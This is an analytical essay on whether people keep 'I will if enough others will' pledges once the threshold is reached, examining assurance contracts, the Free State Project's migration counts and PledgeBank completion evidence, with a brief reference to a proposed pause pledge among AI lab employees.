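# Do people keep "I will if enough others will" pledges once the threshold is reached? The Free State Project, PledgeBank and AI lab employees

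## What is a triggered conditional pledge, and what counts as keeping it?

A conditional pledge is a promise to do something only if a stated number of other people promise it too. The usual wording is "I will do X if N others will", where X can be anything from writing a letter to moving house. N is the threshold, and anyone who makes the pledge is a signer, whether or not they later do X. The pledge is a kind of assurance contract, the economists' name for an arrangement that binds nobody unless enough people join. It is triggered when the last necessary signature comes in, and from then on each signer owes it to all the others to do X.

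About 20,000 people signed a pledge that reached its threshold in the Free State Project, a scheme for moving libertarians to New Hampshire. Many more did so on PledgeBank, a British website where anyone could start a pledge. Nobody could force the signers in either group to keep their promises.

A May 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies this kind of pledge to artificial intelligence. Employees of the frontier AI labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) would pledge to stop work on advancing those models for at least K months once N people at each lab had signed. The proposal has no way to enforce the pledge, so its direct effect on the work would depend on how many signers stopped after the trigger.

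### Why make a promise conditional?

mySociety, the non-profit that built PledgeBank, announced the site in *Looking for PledgeBank Partners* (2004) and said its purpose was to get people past "the fear of acting alone". Its example pledges ranged from writing to a councillor if five neighbours did the same to recycling if 10,000 other people in Britain started too. Londonist (2005) quoted the site as saying that people were afraid of being the only one to turn up to a meeting, or of giving ten pounds to a cause that needed a thousand.

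The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, works the problem through with a flood. A river is rising, and a dike six feet high will hold it. Anything lower fails, and the work is wasted. One resident has to decide whether to dig, and these are her payoffs:

| | The others stay home | The others dig |
|---|---|---|
| She stays home | 0 | 950 |
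| She digs | −100 | 900 |

She does better staying home whatever the others do, but for different reasons. If the others stay home, her work would be wasted, and Tabarrok, following Amartya Sen and David Schmidtz, describes her as lacking assurance. If the others dig, she gets the dike without working, which is free riding.

Now the mayor asks everyone willing to dig to come to the town hall, and says that work will start only if enough people come to finish the dike. Turning up is safe because everyone goes home if too few people come, so the −100 in the table becomes 0. People are still tempted to free ride, since 950 is more than 900. The mayor can remove that temptation by refusing to build unless every resident agrees, but then a single absentee stops the dike from being built and the town floods, so anyone who expects an absentee has little reason to come.

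Tabarrok's own fix is a contract in which a sponsor pays each person who accepts a sum F if fewer than K people accept. If K or more accept, each of them pays S and the sponsor builds something worth V to each person in town. If K is the whole town and V exceeds S, each person does better by accepting, whatever the others do. She gets F instead of nothing if the contract fails, and V − S instead of nothing if it succeeds, since it would have failed without her. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that these refund bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

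All of this is about getting people to sign. Tabarrok addresses the worry that a sponsor might not pay in a note to the 1998 paper, where he says he is assuming an enforceable contract. The signers' payments rest on the same assumption. The mayor counts people who are already standing in the town hall, whereas a website has only their names, and the digging may be months away.

### Money and action

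It is easy to collect a pledge of money without asking the person who made it to decide again. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter charges backers' cards at the deadline if a project has reached its goal, and never charges them if it falls short, according to its page *When is my card charged?*. In *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) uses the term automatic fulfilment for arrangements that remove the later human decision. His example is the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, but the term also fits Kickstarter's card charges.

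A pledge of money can be collected by charging a card, but a pledge to move house or resign can't, so the signer has to decide again after the trigger. She faces the same payoffs as in the original table. If she expects the others to stay home, she expects to lose 100 by digging, and if she expects them to dig, she can stay home and gain 950. Having given her word may matter a lot to her, but the threshold no longer protects her from being the only one who digs. A signer who doesn't keep her promise after the trigger has defected, whether she chose not to or drifted away.

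Even people who would never knowingly free ride can defect. Tabarrok imagines a town where everyone is like this but nobody knows it about the neighbours. Residents who expect the others to stay home will stay home too, because even a scrupulous person doesn't want to waste effort on a lost cause. The same can happen among signers. One sees few people acting and holds back, which gives the next person a reason to hold back too. Such a chain of defections is an unravelling. Less scrupulous signers will hold back even if others are acting. Tabarrok (2017), in *Making Markets Work Better*, quotes David Hume's complaint that in any shared task for a thousand people each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense".

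There is still a case for optimism. In *I'll do it, but only if you do it too*, a blogger admits that we can't be sure people will carry out their pledges, but quotes PledgeBank's view that someone with "a slight desire to do something" becomes much more likely to act once connected to others who want the same. A thousand signatures are at least some evidence that other people mean to turn up. Tabarrok allows that altruism or fear of the neighbours' censure might also lead people to keep their pledges, though he wonders whether that is naive. The theory doesn't predict which of these pressures will prevail.

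The relevant distinction is whether a promise can be collected automatically, and some promises of money cannot be. PledgeBank hosted fundraising pledges, but mySociety's *The story of Pledgebank* (2015) records that the staff looked into holding the money in escrow and decided to let each organiser collect it. Those donors also had to decide twice, once when they pledged and again when they paid. In *Part 2* (2012), the second half of a post-mortem, one of the site's developers dismissed the technical objections to escrow as excuses and wrote that the team disliked the idea of taking money because the site was meant to be about people doing things together. So a Kickstarter success rate is no guide to how many people will act on a pledge, and a record of donations is one only if the donors could have backed out.

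### Promises and threats

Some conditional pledges, called performance pledges, succeed only if people carry them out. A pledge to move to New Hampshire achieves nothing until somebody moves. In a threat pledge, the signers want a concession from someone else, and they don't have to act if they get it. For example, nurses who promise to resign together unless their hospital hires more staff hope to keep their jobs.

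In *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, while a threat does so when it fails. By that distinction, the movers' pledge is a promise and the nurses' is a threat.

So people can sign a threat pledge in good faith with no wish to act on it, and sometimes they should. The Law of Work, a site on Canadian labour law, argues that unionised workers should always vote for a strike, even when they do not want one. In Ontario a union cannot legally strike without a successful vote, so members who vote no weaken their own bargaining position. A 90 per cent strike vote is therefore a poor forecast of how many people would still be on strike in the sixth week, and if the employer gives way, that forecast is never tested.

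When the employer refuses, the signers face the same choice as people who have made a performance pledge. Their threat has already failed to move the employer, and carrying it out would only hurt them unless they expect to make another threat later. Slantchev says the biggest problem with both threats and promises is that the person who made them may have no incentive to follow through. The pledge proposed for AI researchers makes no demand that a lab could meet to call off the walkout, so it is a performance pledge, like a pledge to move house.

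### Five ways a pledge can end

A signer's pledge can end in five ways. It is kept if she does the pledged act by the deadline, and broken if she knows the pledge has been triggered and does not act. It lapses if the organisers lose touch with her, perhaps because she has changed her email address or forgotten that she signed, and the call to act never reaches her. She is released from it if the other side meets the demand. It remains untested if too few people sign or if events remove the occasion for acting.

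Broken and lapsed pledges both count as defections, even if the signer never heard that the threshold had been reached. That may seem harsh, but the other signers were relying on her too, and a list that takes years to fill will contain many people like her.

Being released from a pledge is easy to confuse with never having it tested. Londonist found in June 2005 that the favourite pledge on PledgeBank was to refuse to carry a British identity card. If a government drops an identity card scheme because thousands of people have vowed to refuse, the signers have won and are released. If it drops the scheme to save money, their vow had no part in the decision and was never tested. Nobody had to refuse a card in either case, so it would be wrong to report that all the signers kept their word, or that none of them did.

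### Counting who kept it

The completion rate is the share of signers at the trigger who did the promised act by the deadline. Calculating it requires a list of the distinct people signed up on the day of the trigger and a way to find out what each of them did afterwards. Organisers seldom have both, so they divide the number of people who did something by the sign-up count.

The signup count is usually too high. In mySociety's *Pledgebank and email*, a developer describes the "nasty cases" that arose when one person signed up by email, then by text message, and then tried to convert one into the other. He says he fixed them. A site that doesn't handle such cases will count that person twice, and any site will keep counting people who have since lost interest, moved abroad or died.

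The count of people who acted is unreliable in other ways too. Some acted before the trigger, so although they kept their word, they are no evidence of what happens when a pledge reaches its threshold. Others heard about the campaign and joined in without signing, so they don't show whether signers keep promises. Often the only evidence that people acted is their own report. An undated mySociety staff post, *Sending PledgeBank into the podcast ether*, mentions that a colleague was, the writer thought, adding surveys to ask people later whether they had done their pledge. Surveys are better than not asking, but people who did what they promised are more likely to answer, and some of those who didn't will overstate what they did.

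One can also treat the promise itself as the result, without counting how many people kept it. mySociety's list of what PledgeBank had helped bring about included 1,000 people who had "pledged to move house", alongside a library in Orissa and clean underwear for orphans in Liberia.

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. People in a city pledge to sell their cars within a year if 1,000 residents sign. The counter reaches 1,000, but 100 of the entries are duplicates, so there are 900 signers. Of these, 100 have already sold their cars, leaving 800 who still have to sell theirs. A year later the organisers correctly announce that 600 residents have sold their cars since the campaign began. The 600 include the 100 early sellers, 380 people who never signed, and 120 signers who sold after the trigger.

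| Who counts as having acted | Out of whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 residents who sold a car | 1,000 sign-ups | 60% |
| The 220 signers who sold a car, early or late | 900 signers | 24% |
| The 120 signers who sold after the trigger | 800 signers who still had a car | 15% |

The organisers can say that the pledge was 60 per cent successful, and a sceptic can say that 85 per cent of the people it was meant to move stayed put, and both would be correct. The completion rate, as defined above, is 24 per cent. But 15 per cent is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to rely on other signers after a trigger.

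Addresses that no longer work also complicate the calculation. If 200 of the 800 signers never heard that the threshold had been reached, then 120 of the 600 who did hear, or 20 per cent, sold their cars. In this example we know that the 200 who did not hear kept their cars, but real organisers do not know what the signers they have lost touch with did. If they can confirm 120 sales and cannot trace 200 of the other signers, the share of all 800 who sold their cars is somewhere between 15 and 40 per cent.

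## How many Free State Project signers moved to New Hampshire?

When the Free State Project reached its threshold in February 2016, about 18,000 of its 20,000 signers had not yet moved to New Hampshire. At most 24 per cent of those 18,000 later did. That figure uses the project's own count of movers, which probably includes a few thousand people who lived in New Hampshire all along. Without those people, the share is between 6 and 11 per cent.

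### A list that took fourteen years to fill

In July 2001 Jason Sorens, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, published an essay in the online journal The Libertarian Enterprise. Libertarians want as little government as possible, and their party in the United States kept losing elections. Sorens proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to one small state and take over its politics. He recalls in *The Early Years of the Free State Project* that more than 220 readers wrote to him, and by September the project had a website and a pledge.

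*You Asked, We Answered*, a 2018 history of the project by New Hampshire Public Radio (NHPR), gives the wording of the pledge, which the organisers called a Statement of Intent. Signers stated their "solemn intent" to move within five years after 20,000 participants had signed up. Once there, they would exert the "fullest practical effort" toward a society whose government does no more than protect life, liberty and property. The pledge left the state's name blank. Signers staked only their "sacred honor", according to *Halfway to Freedom in New Hampshire*, a 2010 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

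Once 5,000 people had signed, in the summer of 2003, the project held a vote among them on which of ten states to move to. Sorens says that voters had to post a notarised ballot with photo identification at their own expense, and that over 2,500 did so. About half of the signers therefore did not vote, though some of them may not have minded which state won.

New Hampshire won the vote, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian Group Targets New Hampshire* (2003) lists Wyoming second and Montana third. People had signed before the state was chosen, and not all of them liked the choice. NHPR found that on the project's first message board, one member had said she would leave if the group chose New Hampshire, and another had asked for somewhere warm. Some people who preferred Wyoming formed a separate project, Free State Wyoming, according to the online encyclopedia Citizendium's entry *Free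 State Project*. Sorens gives no figure for those who withdrew after the vote, so it is unclear how many of the first 5,000 were still among the 20,000 in 2016.

Signatures came in slowly. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian Group Eyes State Takeover* (May 2003) reported more than 3,100 members, and The Washington Times (August 2004) reported about 6,000. According to Reason's *The Free State Project Gets Halfway There*, the organisers had hoped to reach 20,000 by 2006, and early planners thought they would give up if they hadn't. They missed the target but carried on, and the ten-thousandth signature came in early 2010.

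PanAm Post's *Free State Project Reaches 90 Percent of Target, Eclipses 18000 Signers* (2015) reported that the organisation passed 18,000 signers in December 2015. On 3 February 2016 the Free State Project (2016) announced that it had reached 20,000 and that this triggered the move. It had taken almost six years to get from 10,000 to 18,000, and less than seven weeks to find the last 2,000 or so. Carla Gericke, the project's president, attributed the late rush to "various social media targeting tools". People who signed in those weeks could see that the threshold was close, which might have made them more serious than someone who signed in 2002, or they may just have clicked on a targeted post. The counts of movers don't separate late signers from early ones.

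Signers now had until February 2021 to move to New Hampshire. Nine out of ten had not yet moved when the announcement called the project the most successful intentional migration movement in American history.

### The First 1000

The project had already tried a smaller pledge. In 2007, with the main list far behind schedule, the organisers looked for 1,000 people who would move without waiting for the other 19,000. Reason's *Free State Update* reported that the search took almost a year and that the 1,000 had agreed to move within two years. More than 7,500 people had signed the main pledge by then. Citizendium gives the deadline for the smaller pledge as the end of 2008.

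The 2008 entry in *Our History*, a timeline on the Free State Project's website, lists 1,000 signers and "over 400 movers" for the campaign. If all of those movers had signed, a little over 40 per cent of signers kept the pledge.

That may be too generous, judging by three counts from about the same time. According to Citizendium, 575 people had moved when the project had 8,674 participants. SourceWatch's *Free State Project* reports that in May 2009 the project's website listed 9,275 participants, 704 of whom had already moved. Two months later, the Associated Press report *Libertarians seek a place in the New Hampshire sun* (Geller, 2009) gave 9,400 participants and about 450 movers, who had joined "250 already there".

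Geller's 450 and 250 add up to 700, almost exactly the website's figure of 704. The 704 were therefore very probably all the participants with a New Hampshire address, and about a third of them had never moved. The 575 must be the same kind of count from some months earlier. Only about 450 people had moved by July 2009, so the 575 can't be a count of movers alone unless a good many had arrived and left again.

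By Geller's figure, only about 450 people had moved for any reason by the middle of 2009, so no more than 45 per cent of the First 1000 can have moved by then. Some of the 450 had come earlier. Gericke moved in 2006, and Geller writes that some of the most spirited members moved immediately after the state vote. The "over 400" in the timeline may well be everyone who had moved by 2008, in which case the rate for the pledge itself was below 40 per cent.

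These were also the project's keenest signers. They had volunteered to go first, by a date two years away rather than after a threshold that might never be reached. Anyone still on the main list in 2016 had either passed up the chance to go early or signed too recently to have had much chance to.

### From 1,909 to 6,232

On the day of the trigger, the project's website listed 1,909 early movers, people who had moved to New Hampshire before the pledge required it. Subtracting them from 20,000 leaves 18,091 signers who were still pledged to move.

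People usually quote a figure of 6,232 movers, from May 2022. It comes from a running count on the project's own home page, so no outsider has audited it. If the count is complete and everyone in it had moved, 4,323 people moved after the trigger (6,232 minus the 1,909 early movers). If all of them were among the 18,091 signers who had not yet moved when the trigger was reached, 23.9 per cent of that group moved. With the early movers included, the completion rate is at most 31 per cent (6,232 out of 20,000).

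The number of movers is lower than these figures for several reasons. The main one, which also confused the 2009 counts, is that people who already live in New Hampshire can join the project. NHPR reported in April 2018 that there were about 4,300 Free Staters, as the project's participants call themselves, in the state. Its reporter had heard that as many as 3,000 of them were natives who had signed up "without having to move an inch". Free State Project's *Liberty Lives in New Hampshire!*, a later sign-up page, welcomes residents and in the next sentence gives "more than 4,900 participants" already in the state. Free State Project's *The Mission* says "more than 6,000 are here". The figures 4,300, 4,900, 6,000 and 6,232 appear to be successive totals from the same count, and the first plainly included residents.

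If the 6,232 included only movers and NHPR's numbers were roughly right, about 4,000 people would have had to arrive between April 2018 and May 2022, after hardly any had come in the first two years. That is hard to believe, even allowing for the pandemic.

It is uncertain how many residents to subtract from NHPR's total of 4,300. Sorens said in 2016 that the state had about 5,000 liberty activists, roughly 2,000 migrants and 3,000 residents (Kitch, 2021, *When it began, ‘I had no idea what it would look like’*). His figure for migrants is close to the 1,909 early movers, which suggests that the number at the trigger, at least, was a count of real moves. But 3,000 residents may be too many. If NHPR's total is right and the 1,909 early movers had stayed, at most about 2,400 of the 4,300 were residents in 2018.

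| Residents within the 6,232 | Moved after the trigger | Share of the 18,091 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,323 | 24% |
| About 2,400 | About 1,900 | 11% |
| About 3,000 | About 1,300 | 7% |

The 20,000 may also have included people who already lived in New Hampshire and so didn't need to move. If 3,000 of the 18,091 were residents, excluding them would raise the figure in the last row from 7 to 9 per cent.

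Some movers were never among the 20,000, either because they came without signing or because they signed after the trigger, when the pledge was no longer conditional. The later sign-up page has no threshold or deadline, only an intent to move "with the Free State Project". It also reports that more than 19,000 people had pledged to move and that 4,900 were already in the state. If those groups are separate, the list had grown to almost 24,000, and perhaps 4,000 people had joined since February 2016. Counting movers from outside the original 20,000 makes the original signers look more reliable than they were.

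The count of 4,323 is also too late, since it dates from May 2022, fifteen months after the deadline. If those people had arrived at an even pace, about 3,460 would have come in time, or 19 per cent of the 18,091. An official count for February 2021 would settle this, but *Our History* has no entries between 2020 and 2023. Kitch, writing eight months after the deadline, says there was "no precise tally" and that the number of migrants had fallen short of the target.

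He also gives a count of 5,223 arrivals, but dates it to 2016, when the project claimed fewer than 2,000. He may have put the wrong year on a recent figure, in which case the highest possible share around the deadline is 18 per cent, close to the estimate that assumes an even pace. Alternatively, the year may be right and the count may include people who already lived in New Hampshire, which would agree with what Sorens was saying at the time. The total would then have grown by only about 1,000 in the six years after the trigger, and about 6 per cent of the waiting signers would have moved. Both explanations have problems. The first requires another 1,000 people to have arrived within seven months of Kitch's article, and the second requires the total to have fallen to 4,300 by 2018.

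Counting unregistered movers would raise the share of signers who moved. The project learns of an arrival when the person reports it, and Free State Project's *Make Your Move to Freedom* still asks people who have moved to let the organisation know. NHPR's reporter remarked that this is a group "that doesn't exactly love the idea of being tracked", so some signers surely kept their word and told nobody. Every 1,000 of them would add five or six percentage points to the share. Even starting from the most favourable count, the share would reach half only if there were about 4,700 unregistered movers, more than the 4,323 movers the project may have counted.

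The organisation's latest estimate, reported in March 2026 by the Concord Monitor, a New Hampshire newspaper, is vaguer than the earlier figures. It says 6,000 to 10,000 people had moved as participants over the past quarter-century. The lower end is below the count from four years earlier, so the range probably reflects how little the organisers know. Even if the upper end is right and all 10,000 were original signers, only 45 per cent of the 18,091 who still had to move when the pledge was triggered had done so ten years later, although the pledge gave them five years.

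All these figures come from the project itself, which is not careful with numbers. In a December 2015 press release, it said that early movers had bought about $40 million of property in New Hampshire. Less than seven weeks later, in the release announcing the trigger, it said they had bought more than $30 million.

### Did people move faster after the trigger?

If the threshold worked as intended, moves should have been rare before it was reached in February 2016 and common afterwards. Between October 2003, when New Hampshire was chosen, and February 2016, 1,909 people moved, or about 155 a year. If the 6,232 were all movers, another 4,323 would have moved in the next six and a quarter years, or about 690 a year, which is more than four times the earlier rate.

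The early average is misleading because the pace had picked up before the trigger. The number of movers rose from 450 in July 2009 (Geller's figure) to 1,909 in February 2016, or about 220 a year. If the 6,232 included 3,000 residents, people moved at about 210 a year after the trigger, roughly the same rate as before. If it included 2,400, the pace rose modestly, to about 310 a year.

Any rise in moves can't be credited to the pledge alone, because the pandemic began eleven months before the deadline and covers about a third of the time between the trigger and the 2022 count. The number of people moving between states rose from almost 7.4 million in 2019 to nearly 7.9 million in 2021, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *More People Moved Across State Lines in 2021 Than in 2019* (2023). That 7 per cent increase would be far too small to explain a rise from 220 movers a year to 690. But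 libertarians felt more strongly than most about lockdowns, and the project courted them. It held its summer festival outdoors in 2020, with hundreds of people, and its timeline lists the event under "In Defiance of Lockdowns". The Concord Monitor's reporter names two things that had fuelled the migration, frustration with Covid restrictions and the popularity of Ron Paul, the libertarian Republican who ran for president. Someone who left a strict state in 2021 for one with fewer rules might well have moved without signing the pledge.

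### Why signers stayed away

The explanations on record come mostly from organisers and onlookers. Few come from signers who stayed at home.

Sorens had foreseen the main obstacle, which was the hardship of moving. In a passage of his 2001 essay that NHPR reproduces, he admitted that people might have to leave friends and family, go through spells of unemployment, and take up careers that were not their first choice. He asked readers whether they had "gone so soft" that they would not accept this for liberty. These were real hardships, and the trigger did not reduce them. Sorens himself was still teaching in Buffalo, New York, in 2009, but he had a post at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire by the time of the trigger.

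Housing made moving more expensive. Scott Sumner, an economist who admired the project, wrote in Econlib's *Congratulations* (2016) that restrictive zoning had pushed up house prices in New Hampshire and might help explain why its population was no longer growing faster than average. He thought the trend toward city living among younger people was the bigger cause. Five years later, Kitch described a "dire shortage of affordable housing" in the state. Reason's *Free State Project Participants*, a report on the trigger, was written by someone who had never signed and who gave "too cold!" as his reason for not going.

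Sorens told Geller that a number of members quit after the attacks of September 2001 because they did not want to join a secession movement, though he said the project wasn't one. Many more drifted away. When NHPR asked how many of the few hundred people in the first online discussions were still involved, he guessed "a handful" and said the large majority were no longer active. If the project lost touch with most of its founding enthusiasts in seventeen years, it will also have lost touch with many of the people who signed a web form in 2004.

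Signers may also have been waiting for one another. A hesitant signer could see only the 2,000 people already in New Hampshire, and if that had been enough for her, she could have moved years earlier. NHPR observed in 2018 that the national press had had little reason to pay attention to the project since the trigger, so an out-of-state signer would have heard little to persuade her that many others were moving.

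FSP Movers' *Trigger The Move*, a post on a site for people planning the move, says that the Free State Project would put more resources into helping signers move sooner. Brave New Coin's *20 thousand Free State Project libertarians pledge move to New Hampshire* mentions some financial and physical help. According to NHPR, Free Staters helped newcomers unpack and find apartments and jobs, gave tours to people who were thinking of signing, and ran a community centre in Manchester. The website now puts prospective movers in touch with people who have already moved.

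The annual conventions also helped people who were considering a move. Peterson (2016) reports in *The Great American Disconnect* that 600 people, a third of them from out of state, attended the convention held just after the pledge reached its threshold. At a session for potential movers, a man from Seattle asked how to get his gun collection across the country, and a woman told him that her rental truck's suspension had failed in Iowa under the weight of 18,000 rounds of ammunition.

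The help was friendly and optional. Nobody published a list of who had moved and who hadn't, and none of these accounts records anyone complaining to signers who missed the February 2021 deadline. The organisers don't seem to have expected most of the remaining signers to move. Peterson reports that they were hoping for at least another 6,000 movers, a third of those who had yet to go. Even by the most favourable count, the number who moved fell well short of that.

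Daniel Gialanella and his family moved from New Jersey to New Hampshire in the summer of 2025, more than ten years after they first heard of the project. In a March 2026 interview with the Concord Monitor, he talked about freedom, school funding and saving several hundred dollars a month in taxes. His move is a success for the project, but it isn't evidence that people move because a deadline is approaching.

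### What a partial migration achieved

A migration that falls short can still be useful, unlike Tabarrok's dike, because a few hundred activists can get things done without the rest of the 20,000. Sorens had calculated that 20,000 would be enough to take over a state of less than a million people. New Hampshire already had more than a million, and only a fraction of the 20,000 came, but the project has had a visible effect.

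The size of the state's House of Representatives helped Free Staters win office. It has 400 members, the most of any state, so a candidate needs few votes to win a seat. Voters elected the first Free Stater, Joel Winters, in 2006. Geller counted four in 2009, and NHPR reported 12 for 2012 and 17 for 2018. They ran as Republicans and Democrats because Libertarian candidates lose. The project claims on its sign-up page that more than 45 have been legislators over the years. The Concord Monitor found at least half a dozen people with ties to the movement in the legislature in 2026, including the House majority leader, Jason Osborne.

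Allies who didn't move to New Hampshire for the project have mattered more in legislative votes than those who did. The New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, which libertarians set up in 2003 to grade legislators, gave 150 representatives an A in 2021, Kitch reports, and all of them were Republicans. *Our History* says that libertarians and classical liberals made up about a quarter of the House by 2025, which is far more people than have ever joined the House after moving under the pledge.

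Sorens (2002) wrote in *A Free State on Quebec's Border?* that the movers would begin by getting rid of unjust state and local laws, including zoning and asset forfeiture, which lets the police keep property they suspect is linked to crime. By 2021 he could cite a reform of forfeiture, lower business taxes, a school choice programme and the right to carry a gun without a licence. He told Kitch that there was "no Utopia at the end of the tunnel". Zoning remained, and he was working at a Catholic college on the housing shortage.

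Supporters think this is a lot to have achieved for the effort. FEE's *New Hampshire Is the Freest State in America. Here’s Why* (2022), an article from a free-market foundation, says the state came top of the Cato Institute's ranking of freedom in the fifty states and credits the project. Sorens co-wrote that ranking. It uses more than 230 measures, so he could hardly have fixed the result, but he did choose what to measure. The project also picked New Hampshire because it already had low taxes and light regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the movers added.

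Critics agree that the project has been effective, and they worry about its influence. Zandra Rice Hawkins runs a website that names Free Staters who stand for office because, she says, many of them do not tell voters why they moved to the state. She told NHPR about two roommates who flipped a coin to decide who would run as a Democrat and who as a Republican. More than 100 people protested outside the State House in March 2026. One of them, Seth Wheeler, told the Concord Monitor that he was running for the legislature to protect public schools from a programme that the Free Staters had backed. Elizabeth Edwards, a Free Stater who won a seat as a Democrat, also had doubts by 2018. She told NHPR that she did not want the project to succeed if it brought in enough parents who refuse vaccines to cause outbreaks of disease.

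Most of what either side cites had little to do with the trigger. When the project announced that it had 20,000 signatures, it listed its victories so far, including resistance to a federal identity card in 2008, same-sex marriage in 2009 and medical cannabis in 2013. Those were the work of fewer than 2,000 early movers, who went before the pledge obliged anyone to. Reason counted 15 Free Staters in the New Hampshire House at the trigger and 17 two years later. The signatures may still have been worth collecting, because they gave the early movers an organisation to join and a reason to think that others might follow. Some people who came for a convention also stayed for good. But the pledge was meant to move people who would not go first, and on the most likely reading of the counts, the early movers outnumbered those who waited for the trigger and then moved.

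A similar scheme in South Carolina did much worse. Christian Exodus wanted conservative Christians to move there in groups of 12,000 and elect a government based on the Ten Commandments. It had about 600 members in August 2004, when Cory Burnell, one of its founders, told ABC News (*S. Carolina Targeted for Christian State*, 2004) that he hoped for at least 50,000 supporters in the state. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Christian Exodus Timeline*, the group eventually claimed just over 1,000 members in South Carolina, but nearly all of them already lived there. Only a handful of families seem to have moved, and Burnell's was not among them.

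## What happened to PledgeBank pledges that reached their targets?

Free State Project supporters used PledgeBank for the First 1000, a pledge to move to New Hampshire within two years. In 2007 a developer listed it among favourite pledges on the blog of mySociety, which ran PledgeBank, and predicted: "OK loads won't move. But hundreds will." This was about right, as the project later counted a little over 400 movers.

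Nobody seems to have published a count of the signers who acted for most of the other pledges that reached their targets. The best evidence comes from a 2009 pledge to write a blog post about a woman in technology, which roughly half the signers seem to have kept. Organisers of money pledges told mySociety that they had collected an average of 70 to 80 per cent of the cash they expected. In the site's first year, only about a fifth of pledges got enough signatures to take effect.

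### How a pledge worked

Anyone could start a PledgeBank pledge without opening an account, by writing a promise and setting a target number of signers and a deadline. When the site launched on 13 June 2005, one of its pledges came from Phil Booth, an opponent of identity cards. mySociety's *More PledgeBank* (2005) quotes his pledge to refuse to register for a card and give £10 to a legal defence fund if 10,000 other people made the same pledge. Signers could pay the £10 as soon as the pledge reached its target, but they couldn't refuse to register until the government asked them to register.

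To sign, a person filled in a web form and clicked on a link that the site sent by email. Three out of about 1,100 people complained that the site had got their name wrong, because the email said what Phil Booth would do. Someone who saw a poster in the street could sign by text message instead. Before the launch, mySociety said it planned to send people who signed this way a reply, charged to their phone, with a web address where they could switch to email.

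Once a pledge reached its target, the site told the creator and the signers. People could keep signing until the deadline, so latecomers joined a pledge that was already certain to go ahead. The creator was then supposed to write to the signers with instructions. mySociety's *Awooga! Awooga!* (2005), written eleven days after the launch, says that lots of creators had not done so, partly because of a bug in the form. The developer added an email that reminded creators to write a few days after the target was reached. Signers who joined by text were harder to organise, because each message cost money and the plan allowed the creator only one.

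Nobody enforced PledgeBank pledges. The site "operates entirely on trust", a reader named Pete wrote in a comment on *Part 1* (2012), the first half of a post-mortem by Francis Irving, one of the site's developers. The developers wanted to keep signers' email addresses private, so a signer couldn't email the others individually to find out whether they were acting. She could instead ask on the pledge's public comments page or on an optional mailing list.

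### How many pledges reached their targets?

mySociety's *PledgeBank turns 1* (2006) gives the figures for the first year. People had started 1,863 pledges, of which 295 had succeeded, 1,272 had failed and 296 were still open. That is a success rate of 19 per cent among the pledges that had been decided. The site had collected 44,585 signatures from 37,775 people, or about 24 signatures per pledge, so most pledges must have been far smaller than Booth's. mySociety's later histories of the site don't update these totals, though Irving wrote in 2012 that pledges were still succeeding every week.

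The 19 per cent is not a completion rate, and it depends heavily on the targets creators chose. *PledgeBank (again)* (Bertram, 2005) describes a pledge to give 1 per cent of income to charity. It failed to find 400 signers, so its creator, Nicola, started again with a target of 100. With a little under two weeks left, she was 32 short. If she found them, the same idea would count in the statistics as one failure and one success.

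A creator could also make success easy by asking for very little. One commenter on Irving's post-mortem remembered a time when pledges such as a promise to cherish one's children, if ten others would do the same, "clogged the place up". Signers could have kept that pledge without changing anything they did. Such pledges would raise the site's overall success rate and any overall completion rate.

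### Did mySociety ask signers whether they had acted?

When a reader of the birthday post asked how well pledges had turned into action, mySociety replied that it believed the follow-through was "pretty good", because reaching a target was a real achievement that put signers under peer pressure to act. So far it had formally measured only money pledges, by asking their creators how much of the cash they expected had arrived. The answers ranged from half to about twice the expected amount, and averaged 70 to 80 per cent.

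That is encouraging for promises nobody could collect automatically, but it measures the money raised rather than how many people paid. A few generous donors can make up for many who never pay, and the collection that raised double what its creator expected will have pulled the average up. If nine pledges each raised 62 per cent of what their creators expected and a tenth raised 200 per cent, the average would be 76 per cent. mySociety didn't say how many creators answered or how they worked out what to expect.

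Some of these collections clearly produced the money. mySociety's *Ebbsfleet United buy Michael Gash using PledgeBank* reports that over a thousand supporters of a football club raised more than £20,000, enough to buy a striker from Cambridge City. That is about £20 each, but there is no figure for the total they had pledged.

mySociety also told its questioner that it liked the idea of asking everyone in a successful pledge whether they had acted. It had waited until the site was a year old to see how people used it. In 2007 a developer reported on the mySociety blog that he had added survey emails asking signers whether they had done their pledge.

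mySociety did ask, but it doesn't seem to have published the answers. The history it wrote when it closed the site in 2015 lists achievements but gives no completion rate. *Discontinued civic tech conference* (Somerville, 2024), a retrospective by the head of development at SocietyWorks, mySociety's trading subsidiary, doesn't give one either. *Part 2* of Irving's post-mortem may explain why. In it, he admits that the team kept adding features and wasn't "testing hypotheses and measuring what we did". Since there is no known completion rate for PledgeBank as a whole, the evidence has to come from individual pledges.

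### Ada Lovelace Day

In January 2009 Suw Charman-Anderson pledged to publish a blog post on 24 March about a woman in technology she admired if 1,000 other people would do the same. Her campaign, Ada Lovelace Day, was named after the nineteenth-century mathematician often called the first computer programmer. Finding Ada (2009), her campaign site, explained that women seem to need female role models more than men need male ones.

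OnTheWight's *Happy Ada Lovelace Day* reported 1,890 signatures on the day, "growing by the minute", and the final total was 1,980. The organisers set up an online collection where participants could log their posts. According to Finding Ada, it held well over 1,100 posts a month after Ada Lovelace Day.

Dividing 1,100 posts by 1,980 signers gives 56 per cent, but the organisers had not yet removed duplicates and spam. Some posts may also have come from non-signers, since 1,400 people had joined the event through Facebook and could take part without PledgeBank. The count may also have missed posts by signers, since Finding Ada says there were countless more elsewhere on the internet. If a quarter of the entries were spam, duplicates or the work of non-signers, and no signer posted anywhere else, the share of signers who posted would be about 42 per cent. If every entry was a signer's and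 another 400 signers wrote posts without logging them, it would be about 76 per cent. These error sizes are guesses, but they show why the estimate can't be more precise than "roughly half".

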